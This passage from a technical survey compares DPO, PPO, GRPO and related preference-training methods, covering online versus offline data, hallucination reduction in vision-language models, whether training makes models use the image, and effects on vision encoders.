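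Training also stops well before the optimum, and the result depends on the path the updates take. Suppose the policy stores a separate adjustable number for each answer, and $y_3$ starts with a probability of 0.001. Each DPO update raises the number for $y_1$, lowers the one for $y_2$ and leaves the one for $y_3$ unchanged. The policy then moves towards $y_1$, as it would under PPO. For $y_3$ to gain, an update to one answer has to affect others too. This can happen in a neural network. Razin and colleagues found that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

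Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers, using pairs that covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated uncovered answers too, but PPO still gave them low probabilities, which the researchers attribute to its KL penalty. The theorem's strict gap does not explain this result, because the reference probability was 0.11 rather than zero. The result supports the more modest claim that PPO applies the KL penalty to whatever the policy produces, while DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on recorded answers.

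### PPO and DPO on text

Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on text models. In one experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety and helpfulness. The helpfulness scores below are relative to Beaver, a model that the dataset's developers released.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
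| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after more SFT, on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Four rounds of iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

Both the extra SFT and iterative DPO brought the model and the data closer together, the first by changing the model and the second by collecting new pairs. Both made DPO much safer. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but remained far less helpful. On a set of general conversations, a separate reward model gave average scores of 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO, so collecting new pairs closed a little over 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO.

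Programming was much harder for DPO. With a 34-billion-parameter model, SFT solved 38.6% of introductory problems within five attempts, iterative DPO 34.2% and PPO 44.4%. On a harder set of competition problems, DPO trained on recorded solutions produced meaningless code and solved none. The labels were nearly perfect because they came from running test cases. But in the introductory experiment, the model often failed to write any correct program. The researchers then used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer, so iterative DPO was still learning partly from other people's programs.

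PPO also needed careful tuning to succeed. A basic version with a batch size of 64 solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half the SFT model's score. Normalising the advantages, enlarging the batch and slowly updating the reference model raised this to 44.4%, a gain more than twice the gap between PPO and iterative DPO. These 2024 results are evidence that PPO works well when well tuned, but they do not separate the effect of its objective from that of its data.

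### Changing the answers but not the loss

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, separated the effect of where the answers come from from the effect of the loss by using the same loss throughout. That loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the difference between two log-ratios towards a fixed target. The offline version learned from recorded answers, and the online version learned from answers that the policy wrote during training.

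An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges. The offline policy learned directly from its labels, while the online policy used a smaller preference model trained on those labels. Both policies had 770 million parameters. The online policy had higher peak performance on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model, but the difference was small on two of the datasets. The researchers tried many settings for the offline policy and only one for the online policy, so better tuning does not explain the online policy's advantage.

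Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations.

- **Coverage.** Perhaps online training simply sees a wider range of answers. The researchers saved everything from an online run, shuffled it and used it for offline training. This barely helped, except on one dataset of chatbot conversations. Replaying the same data in its original order reproduced the online run, and a little shuffling did no harm.
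- **Quality.** Pairs written by the fully trained online policy were much better than the recorded answers, but an offline policy trained on them improved only slightly on the SFT model.
- **Ranking.** Offline policies were better than online ones at picking the preferred answer in recorded pairs, but wrote worse answers. Among offline policies, better ranking did not go with better writing.
- **Loss.** Replacing IPO with SFT on the winning answer left a gap on most of the datasets. In this case, however, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training.
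- **Size.** The gap shrank only slowly in policies with up to 11 billion parameters.

The shuffling test is the strongest evidence that timing matters, because both runs used the same answers, labels and loss. An answer seems to be most useful when the policy is still likely to generate it. In another test, offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. But the team measured training effort by KL divergence instead of computation, and did not use the best models of the time.

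### Offline, semi-online and online training

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes experiments at Meta that varied both the loss and how often the training answers were renewed. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers written by a separate copy of the model, which they updated every $s$ training steps. Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and offline when the copy is never updated. Even offline DPO therefore used the model's own answers, but all of them came from the model as it was before training.

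A program checked answers to mathematics problems. For each chat request, a reward model scored several answers, and DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two chat tests. GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
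| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, updating the copy every 100 steps was enough to match fully online training, and DPO and GRPO performed almost equally well. On chat, GRPO did worse than online DPO on one test and better on the other, but both methods did far better than offline DPO.

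Pairing every correct answer with every wrong one did not substantially change the results, nor did adding GRPO's loss to DPO's. Adding an SFT term did not help either, although Wang and colleagues had found one useful for training on recorded pairs. The Meta team explains that the preferred answers lost little probability during online training, so there was little for the term to correct. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found that the recorded winning answers lost the most probability in offline training. Likelihood displacement may therefore result partly from training on old data.

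The experiments used only one starting model, and DPO runs often diverged suddenly. On chat, updating the copy every 100 steps was too unstable to use. The researchers never trained GRPO on old answers, so we don't know whether doing so would have harmed its results as much as it harmed DPO's.

A model's fresh answers are less useful for training when few of them are correct. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods on school mathematics problems. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, a form of online RL scored 32.5%, slightly below the best offline methods, and used 46 times as much compute. With 1.5 billion parameters, the same form of online RL scored 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.8% for DPO. The larger model produced enough correct solutions to learn from. None of the DPO loss variants it tested did significantly better than the original.

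### Why new answers might help

These results are puzzling because a reward model trained on preference pairs contains no information beyond what is in the pairs, and the policy's own answers add none. Swamy and colleagues looked for an explanation in experiments on text summarisation, using DPO for both offline and online training. They found evidence against several proposed explanations, including that sampling from the policy makes optimisation easier.

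One explanation for the advantage of online training over offline DPO is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from preference pairs, and online training then searches only for policies that score well under that rule. Offline DPO has to learn directly how to write good answers. Tang and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation, because a preference model ranked answers more accurately than a policy of the same size.

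If Swamy and colleagues are right, fresh answers are useful mainly because a good judge labels them. For images, claim-by-claim checks like RLAIF-V's may be good enough, but not a judge that interprets images poorly, such as the reward model in LLaVA-RLHF before it received captions.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses how the range of answers that the policy samples changes during training, which earlier theory treated as fixed. As the policy improves, its new pairs can compare better answers with one another. The theoretical analysis in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* finds that standard DPO, online DPO and RL with a reward model can each perform best, depending on what the policy and the reward model cannot represent.

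Some evidence also suggests that the loss shapes training regardless of who wrote the answers. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examined how preferred and rejected answers contribute to DPO's updates in a small text model, and found a similar pattern with fresh and recorded pairs. However, the study looked at the direction of the updates, and updates in similar directions can still lead to different final performance.

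### Answers that the model would almost never give

Vision-language researchers often take the preferred answer from a stronger model or a person. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that a model learns little from such answers if it would almost never write them itself.

Their argument starts from the KL penalty, under which the best policy scales each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. An answer whose probability starts near zero therefore stays near zero unless its reward is very large. Suppose the reference model is $10^{15}$ times less likely to write GPT-4V's corrected description than its own usual one. If the correction's reward is 2 points higher and $\beta = 0.1$, its relative probability rises by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about $5 \times 10^8$. The trained model is still about two million times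 more likely to write the usual description.

DPO's weighting adds to the problem, because a pair's weight depends on how much the probabilities change, not on how large they are. If training makes the correction $10^{10}$ times more likely and doesn't change the probability of the rejected answer, the margin is $0.1 \times 23 = 2.3$ and the weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. The correction is still $10^5$ times less likely than the usual description.

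PPO can't learn these corrections either, because it has the same objective as DPO. Yang and colleagues say this problem affects only DPO, because PPO samples its own answers, but that sampling only keeps PPO from using updates on the corrections.

OPA-DPO makes corrected answers more likely under the model before DPO begins. The model first describes a set of images. GPT-4V then rates each sentence for hallucination and rewrites the wrong ones with as few changes as possible. The researchers then fine-tune the model on these corrected answers and on good answers from an existing dataset. The fine-tuned model is both the starting point and the reference model for DPO, which trains the model to prefer both kinds of answer to the originals. The DPO stage also includes a term that supports the preferred answers and another that compares the original image with a partly masked one.

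The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on 4,800 examples. The first two columns come from AMBER, a test of image descriptions, and the third from Object HalBench.

| Training | Answers with a hallucination | Objects covered | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| SFT only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
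| SFT, then DPO (OPA-DPO) | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |
| RLAIF-V | 16.2% | 50.4% | 16.0% |

OPA-DPO had lower hallucination rates than RLAIF-V on these two tests with less than a third of the data, although RLAIF-V did better on MMHal-Bench. The model also became more cautious and mentioned fewer of the objects in the picture.

To check their explanation, Yang and colleagues measured the probability of 200 heavily corrected answers. Plain DPO hardly changed it, but OPA-DPO raised it considerably. Plain DPO still reduced hallucination by about a third on AMBER, so the model must have learned something from the pairs, perhaps to make the rejected answers less likely.

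The AMBER results don't fully settle whether SFT makes DPO more effective or just adds its own benefit. SFT alone lowered the hallucination rate by 11.5 points, DPO alone by 12.1 and the two together by 23.1, which is about the sum. With the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 10.4, 4.3 and 19.0 points. Here the combined reduction is larger than the sum, which better fits the researchers' explanation that SFT makes DPO more effective.

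### Preferred answers from the model itself

Another solution is to let the model write the preferred answers too. In RLAIF-V, replacing the model's own preferred answers with human-written ones greatly increased hallucination. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with a different labeller.

They also offer a theoretical reason. Suppose a model's most likely next word is a hallucination, such as "woman", and training raises the probability of "nobody" because it appears in an expert's answer. They prove that this update does not make any other correct word, such as "none", more likely relative to "woman". If the model writes its own answers, "woman" will appear among them and training can lower its probability directly. However, the proof doesn't cover the expert's own word. "Nobody" could still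 become more likely than "woman", so the proof doesn't show that training on expert answers must fail.

The researchers first trained LLaVA-1.5 7B with a round of DPO, using reference answers from existing datasets as the preferred answers. The model then generated five new answers to each question, and a classifier that was also given the correct answer estimated how likely each one was to contain a hallucination. The researchers used the answer least likely to contain a hallucination as the preferred answer and the most likely as the rejected one. They dropped questions where the classifier labelled all five answers the same way. For comparison, they replaced the preferred answers with the dataset's reference answers and kept the same DPO loss.

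| Second round of training | Captions with a hallucinated object | Hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (first round only) | 48.7% | 50% |
| Dataset's preferred answers | 24.3% | 48% |
| Model's own preferred answers | 13.7% | 34% |
| Model's own answers, no questions dropped | 19.0% | 65% |

The second and third rows used the same loss and rejected answers, so comparing them gives good evidence for using the model's own preferred answers. But the reference answers may have differed from the model's own in style and length, which could give DPO something other than accuracy to learn. The last row shows that careful selection also matters, because without it the model's own answers did worse on MMHal-Bench than the dataset's.

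*VaPR* (2025) provides evidence against training on a model's own answers. It created rejected answers by editing good ones while keeping the style and length similar. Models trained on these pairs consistently beat models trained with SIMA, a method that uses self-generated pairs. SIMA brought little or no improvement and often made models worse. In about 20% of its pairs, the two answers were identical, so DPO could learn nothing from them. A model's own answers are therefore useful only if they differ in quality and the labeller can tell which is better.

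### The missing experiment

All these image experiments used DPO, so they can't show whether deep RL's objective has any advantage of its own. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) finds that a DPO-based method reduces hallucination more than GRPO does on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But the GRPO training rewarded accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects, so the two methods differed in data and feedback as well as loss.

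In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA 1.6 with DPO, online DPO, a mixture of the two, PPO and RLOO. RLOO is an RL algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same question. Mixing recorded and new pairs helped in some cases. However, a larger version of LLaVA labelled the pairs for online DPO, while PPO and RLOO used a trained reward model, so a difference in results between online DPO and the two RL methods could come from the feedback rather than the algorithm.

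A cleaner experiment would start every run from the same vision-language model and use the same images, questions and labeller. The model would write two answers to each question, and the labeller would score both. DPO would receive them as a preference pair and GRPO as a group of two. Researchers would run each loss three ways, with answers written once before training, renewed every 100 steps, and renewed at every step. For text, *Apertus 1.5* has already used the same set of prompts for offline and online DPO, discarding the recorded answers for the online stage.

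Equal computation is harder to arrange, because offline training uses much less of it to generate answers. The researchers should let offline training use the difference for more questions or a better labeller. They would also need to measure how much of each image the answers cover, since a model can avoid hallucinations by saying less.

If deep RL does better because it trains on newer answers, DPO and GRPO should improve by similar amounts as the answers become newer. If it does better because of its objective, GRPO should beat DPO even when both train on the same old answers.

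## Whether training makes the model rely on the image

Fresh answers and accurate labels don't guarantee that a model learns to use the image, because it can often tell which answer a labeller preferred, or guess the right one, from the text alone. If the preferred answers in a dataset tend to be more cautious than the rejected ones, DPO can lower its loss by making cautious answers more likely for every image, including pictures of motorcycles that do have riders. Similarly, if a deep RL rule gives 1 point for saying that a motorcycle has two wheels, a policy that guesses from the question gets the same reward as one that counts the wheels in the image. A reward model with poor vision, like LLaVA-RLHF's before it received captions, can't correct this.

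Ignoring the image works only to the extent that the text predicts the label. Developers could limit this shortcut by asking the same question about many images that have different answers. They can also change the training objective so that the shortcut no longer helps.

### Training on preferences without the images

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested in *mDPO* whether DPO used the images in its training data. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, the earlier version of VLFeedback, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images did about as well as the first, or slightly better.

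They call the problem "unconditional preference", because the model learns to prefer a kind of answer whatever the image shows. But ordinary DPO had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28 on a scale of 0 to 6, so there was little improvement to lose by removing the images. The test is good evidence that the images contributed almost nothing to DPO in this setting, but weaker evidence that the trained model ignores images when it answers.

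### Pairs that differ only in the image

The mDPO method adds a second kind of preference pair, in which the question and answer stay the same and the image changes. Let $\rho(y\mid I)$ be the log-ratio of answer $y$ given image $I$, and let $I'$ be a damaged copy of the image. The extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w\mid I) - \rho(y_w\mid I')]\big).$$

If training makes the preferred answer more likely by the same factor for both images, the two log-ratios cancel and the loss stays at $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The loss can fall only if training changes the answer's likelihood by a different factor for each image.

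One easy way to do that is to make the answer less likely with the damaged image and change nothing else. Ordinary DPO also lets the preferred answer lose probability. Wang and colleagues therefore add an anchor, which encourages the implicit reward of the preferred answer to stay above a fixed value $\delta$, normally 0:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w\mid I) - \delta\big).$$

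With $\beta = 0.1$, this loss is 0.60 if the log-ratio of "no one is riding it" is $+2$, and 0.91 if it is $-4$. The quality loss in mixed preference optimisation (MPO) contains the same term, but MPO's threshold can fall with the rewards, whereas mDPO's anchor stays fixed. The complete mDPO loss is the sum of the DPO, image and anchor losses.

The table compares models trained on the same 10,000 pairs. The hallucination columns come from MMHal-Bench, Object HalBench and AMBER, in that order. The last column gives the share of objects in AMBER's pictures that the model mentions.

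| Model | Training | Answers with a hallucination (MMHal) | Captions with a hallucinated object | Answers with a hallucination (AMBER) | Objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | None | 58% | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Bunny 3B | DPO | 56% | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny 3B | mDPO | 42% | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | None | 57% | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | DPO | 65% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
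| LLaVA-1.5 7B | mDPO | 54% | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

Bunny improved partly because its responses covered fewer of the objects in the pictures. LLaVA's coverage stayed slightly above its starting level, so lower coverage doesn't explain the improvement in both models.

The largest gains were on questions with a false premise, like the one about the parked motorcycle's rider. Bunny's score on these was 0.83 out of 6 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. MMHal-Bench has only 12 such questions, but a model that follows the text rather than the image will get them wrong.

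The two added losses work better together. With DPO alone, Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 44.3%. Adding only the anchor lowered it by 4 points, adding only the image pairs lowered it by 10, and adding both lowered it by 17. This would be expected if image pairs without an anchor sometimes teach the model only to distrust damaged images.

The choice of damaged image also matters. A random crop of 0–20% worked best, although the paper does not make clear whether this is the share kept or removed. When an unrelated image was used instead, 40.7% of captions still contained a hallucinated object, probably because the difference was too easy to spot. OPA-DPO and IRIS include similar comparisons with a masked or degraded image.

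### Similar images and blocked attention

Cropping produces images that a model would rarely be given in use. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RE-ALIGN*, replace the crop with a real photograph that resembles the original. A strong vision-language model first writes the preferred answer, then blanks out the words that describe objects, attributes or relationships. The method then searches the training set for the most similar images and has a model fill in the blanks using one of them. For the parked motorcycle, it might find a photograph of a woman riding a similar one and produce "a woman is riding it".

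If the new text differs enough from the original, it becomes the rejected answer, and the retrieved photograph becomes $I'$ in the image loss. Otherwise the method tries the next most similar image. Without this check, the method could retrieve a second photograph of a parked motorcycle, and the preferred answer would be true of both images. The loss would then train the model to give a correct description a lower probability.

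The gains were small. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, LLaVA-1.5 7B improved from 88.1 to 88.7 on the easiest part and from 85.10 to 85.16 on the hardest. Its overall accuracy on HallusionBench, which tests for visual illusions and language-driven mistakes, rose from 46.3% to 47.6%. Using more natural image pairs is a reasonable idea, but these results don't show that they work better than crops, because the study used different data and mostly different tests from mDPO's.

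*Staying VIGILant* leaves the image intact but blocks the model's access to it through attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on other tokens as it computes each new one. The paper's method, VIGIL, runs the model twice on the same image and preferred answer. In the second run, the text tokens can't attend to the image tokens in any layer, so the model effectively can't see the image. This run replaces $I'$ in the image loss for both the policy and the reference model.

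VIGIL reduces the weight of this loss when the image already makes a large difference. The weight is

$$\alpha = 1 - \tanh\big|\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid \text{blind},x)\big|.$$

The weight is 0.54 when the two log-probabilities differ by 0.5, but only 0.04 when they differ by 2. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the difference, the weight also falls when seeing the image makes the preferred answer much *less* likely, which is when the model most needs correcting.

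With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VIGIL scored 86.9 on the hardest part of POPE, compared with 82.8 for DPO. Blocking attention worked better than blurring, shuffling or blacking out the image, and blacking it out worked worst.

Another test grouped POPE questions by how much the model's predictions changed without the image. VIGIL scored 89.2 and DPO 88.5 on the questions that depended least on the image, but VIGIL scored 87.5 and DPO 78.2 on those that depended most. VIGIL was also more accurate than DPO at finding the object that a phrase describes (49.5% against 44.8%), without any training on object positions. Both results suggest that the model had learned to use the image more, and not just to answer "no" more often.

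VIGIL reduced hallucination more than the paper's version of GRPO, which had no image term, but plain DPO did not.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | POPE, hardest part | MMHal-Bench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.8 | 36.8 | 48.0 |
| GRPO | 84.1 | 37.5 | 50.1 |
| VIGIL | 86.9 | 40.2 | 49.5 |

VIGIL's advantage over GRPO therefore seems to come from what it adds to DPO. The paper argues that adding an equivalent comparison to GRPO would take a lot of computation, because the developer would have to build and score blind versions of every answer in a group. An earlier method had already added such a comparison with less computation.

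### An image term for deep RL

In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) began by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on about 39,000 questions with known answers. They then examined 200 of its mistakes on four benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and logic. In 67% of cases, the model had misread the image, for example by matching a label to the wrong side of a triangle. The rest were errors in reasoning or calculation, or final answers that contradicted the steps before them.

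The researchers attribute the errors to GRPO's objective, which gives no direct incentive to ground an answer in the image. However, the analysis doesn't include the model before training, so the errors could predate it. A model can also attend closely to a diagram and still misread it.

Their method, perception-aware policy optimisation (PAPO), reuses the answers that GRPO has already generated. For each answer $y$, it computes the probability once with the intact image and once with a copy in which about 60% of the small square patches are black. The ratio of the two probabilities is

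$$q = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid I_{\text{mask}},x)},$$

and PAPO adds $\gamma\,(q - \log q - 1)$ to the objective, where $\gamma$ sets the weight. This is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the full image. GRPO's usual KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, whereas this term pushes the policy away from its own behaviour with a masked image.

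If masking the image doesn't change the probability of an answer, $q = 1$ and the term is 0. The term is about 0.31 if the intact image doubles that probability, and about 0.19 if it halves it. PAPO's extra term therefore rewards the model whenever the image changes an answer's probability, whether up or down, and the reward for correct answers has to steer those changes toward correct answers.

The term also has no upper limit, so the model can exploit it. With the term's weight $\gamma$ set to 0.04, the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for GRPO alone. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at half that weight and put unrelated words into its reasoning. Because the model's output became more random with both images before it collapsed, Wang and colleagues added a penalty on randomness, which prevented collapse at moderate weights.

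The table shows average accuracy on all the benchmarks and on those that depend most on the image. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Model and algorithm | All tests | All tests, with PAPO | Image-dependent tests | Image-dependent tests, with PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO without KL penalty | 50.2 | 53.2 | 45.5 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 | 54.1 | 59.4 |
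| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO without KL penalty | 61.3 | 61.5 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO with randomness penalty | 62.3 | 63.2 | 59.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 | 44.0 | 46.7 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 17.5% is a relative improvement over a DAPO run that had collapsed. The improvement over the stabilised run in the table is less than one point. For the 7-billion-parameter model, removing GRPO's usual KL penalty helped almost as much as adding PAPO. Three quarters of that model's gain over GRPO on image-dependent tests came from a single counting test, on which accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%.

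The case for PAPO is stronger with the 3-billion-parameter model, where it added about 3 points even when neither run used the KL penalty. A second manual check found 30.5% fewer perception errors with PAPO than with GRPO. Like VIGIL, PAPO worked less well when the comparison image was completely black. The researchers suggest that using a black image encourages the model to attend to an image regardless of its content.

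### Longer reasoning and attention to the image

Developers often use deep RL to make a model reason at length before it answers, but long reasoning could make the model rely less on the image. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. On five tests of perception and hallucination, the reasoning models did worse than the originals at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. Models trained only with RL did better than those trained with SFT and then RL, but still worse than the originals.

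The reasoning models also attended less to image tokens and more to the instructions, especially in the deeper layers. When Liu and colleagues made the reasoning longer, attention to the image fell further. In one example, a model found a grey wall after reasoning at normal length but missed it after reasoning for longer.

Attention is an imperfect measure of how much a model uses the image. Attention weights add up to 1, so each added token of reasoning can take some attention from the image even if the model has already extracted what it needs. A more informative experiment measured accuracy at different reasoning lengths. The researchers averaged the model's internal states separately over long and short pieces of reasoning, then added a multiple of the difference to the model's states while it was answering. This made the reasoning longer or shorter without changing the question.

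As the reasoning got longer, accuracy usually rose and then fell. The best length was greater for mathematics than for questions that test hallucination, and leaving the reasoning empty hurt performance on both. Some reasoning therefore helps the model perceive images, at least after it has been trained to reason.

To summarise this trade-off, Liu and colleagues plotted perception accuracy against reasoning accuracy at several lengths and measured the area under the curve, where a larger area means a better balance. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, Ocean-R1, trained only with RL, had the highest value at 0.63, and R1-OneVision, trained with SFT and RL, had the lowest at 0.46. But OpenVLThinker, which also used both stages, scored 0.54, higher than one of the RL-only models. These models differ in training data as well as method, and the study did not retrain any of them under matched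 conditions. The results are a good reason to test perception after reasoning training, but they can't establish that RL caused the decline or that SFT made it worse.

PAPO suggests that the decline is avoidable. Its models also reason before they answer, and in the examples Wang and colleagues visualised, these models paid more attention to the image than models trained with GRPO did.

### Effects on the vision encoder

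The methods so far try to make the language model use the image features it receives, but training can also improve the features themselves. Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, studied this by training whole models and then testing their vision encoders separately. Their main experiments compare SFT with DPO, which they count as RL.

They joined SigLIP2 encoders of 86 million to 1 billion parameters to Qwen2.5 language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. After a first stage of training on 3.2 million examples, they trained each model on 20,000 more from the dataset built for MPO. One version was trained with DPO on both the preferred and rejected answers, and the other with SFT on only the preferred answers. Both methods updated the encoder.

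With a 3-billion-parameter language model and the second-smallest encoder, DPO scored 4.2 points higher than SFT on questions about text and charts and 2.4 points higher on vision-centred questions, such as counting objects or judging depth. On questions that rely more on knowledge, the difference was 0.3 points, so DPO's advantage was greatest where the image matters most. DPO also did better on NaturalBench, whose questions are hard to guess from the text alone. On its strictest measure, a smaller model scored 25.1% after DPO and 16.5% after SFT.

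Much of the 4.2-point difference comes from one benchmark, ChartQA, where DPO scored 65.4 and SFT 55.1. On the other three text and chart tests, the gap averaged about 2 points. The dataset may also have favoured DPO, because its preferred answers are sometimes long and contain special markers for reasoning. Song and colleagues checked this with a larger encoder by keeping only preferred answers of fewer than 30 words. DPO's lead on text and charts shrank from 3.3 points to 0.1, but its lead on vision-centred questions stayed at 2.2, so the vision-centred result is more reliable.

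SFT may also have damaged abilities the models already had. When 80% of the training examples were long or contained the special markers, SFT's average score fell from 62.2 to 53.2, while DPO's held steady. In another experiment, DPO scored 60.4 with 3,000 examples and SFT scored 59.5 with 40,000, which Song and colleagues see as a sign of DPO's efficiency. But DPO reached only 61.3 with 40,000 examples, and its learning rate was a fifth of SFT's, so it may have preserved the original model more than improved it. Scores from before this stage of training would show which explanation is right.

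The researchers detached the encoders and trained a simple classifier on their features. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, accuracy was about 2 points higher with features from DPO-trained models than with those from SFT-trained models. The DPO features were also better for identifying which parts of a picture belong to which object. One possible reason is that DPO's update subtracts the effect of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one. Parts of the image that support both answers then largely cancel, leaving those that distinguish them. Maps of the training signal fit this idea. For specific questions, DPO's signal was concentrated on the relevant part of the picture, while SFT's was more scattered. For requests to describe the whole image, the two signals looked alike.

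The improved encoders also raised scores when paired with a new language model. The new model averaged 52.4 with the original 400-million-parameter SigLIP2 encoder, 54.6 with the encoder trained by SFT throughout, and 55.6 with the encoder trained with DPO as the last stage. Most of the improvement thus came from training the encoder alongside a language model, and DPO added one more point.

Song and colleagues also ran smaller comparisons with deep RL. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 1,500 steps with either GRPO or SFT, using the software from VLM-R1. The GRPO model scored 3.4 points higher on vision-centred questions, and its encoder scored 1.9 points higher on ImageNet. For PPO, they compared the released LLaVA-RLHF model with an SFT version and found an average gain of 1.5 points. That comparison can't show how PPO affects the encoder, because LLaVA-RLHF keeps it frozen. PPO also benefited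 from a larger reward model. MPO scored slightly higher than DPO on average and had much the same effect on the encoder.

DPO and GRPO improved the encoder by similar amounts over SFT, but on different models and data, and no run compared them directly. These results don't contradict those of Liu and colleagues, who compared reasoning models with the models they started from. Deep RL could weaken perception relative to the starting model and still harm it less than SFT does.

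Better visual features help only if the language model uses them. *Staying VIGILant* cites studies in which models had the right visual information internally but still gave the answer that the text made more likely. Many developers' current recipes also can't improve the encoder through DPO or reinforcement learning, because they don't update it at those stages. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder stayed frozen during DPO, and Ovis2.5's GRPO stage updated only the language model.

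### Testing both methods without the images

Researchers could extend the mDPO test to deep RL. They would train copies of one vision-language model with DPO and GRPO on the same questions, once with the images and once without. If a method still produces most of its improvement without the images, the model has learned mainly from the text. Adding the same masked-image comparison to both methods would then show whether one method benefits more from it than the other.

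The final test should pair each question with two images that have different correct answers, and the model should get credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that guesses from the text will give the same answer twice and fail. For open-ended descriptions, the researchers would also need to count the objects the model mentions and compare answers after similar amounts of reasoning.

Half the runs should keep the vision encoder frozen. If DPO or GRPO does better only when the encoder can change, its advantage comes from better visual features. If it does better with a frozen encoder too, the language model has learned to make more use of the existing features.

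## Reasoning in steps over images and text

Reading an image correctly is often only the first step towards an answer. To solve a geometry problem, a model also has to choose a method and calculate, and a mistake at any point can spoil the result. Training should discourage the faulty step without discouraging the sound ones around it. This is hard for both DPO and deep RL because, in their usual forms, they use feedback only on the whole answer.

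### How a chain of steps goes wrong

Suppose a diagram shows a right-angled triangle and the question asks for its perimeter. The sides that form the right angle are labelled 6 and 8. A correct solution reads the labels, works out the third side as $\sqrt{6^2+8^2}=10$, and adds the three sides to get 24. The table shows three faulty solutions.

| Fault | Reading of the diagram | Next step | Final answer |
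|---|---|---|---|
| Misread image | The side of length 8 is opposite the right angle | Third side is $\sqrt{8^2-6^2}\approx 5.3$ | 19.3 |
| Wrong inference | 6 and 8 form the right angle | Third side is $6+8=14$ | 28 |
| Wrong method, right answer | 6 and 8 form the right angle | $\tfrac12\times 6\times 8=24$ | 24 |

The first solution contains no error after the misreading. The last one calculates the area instead of the perimeter, and for this triangle the two numbers happen to be the same.

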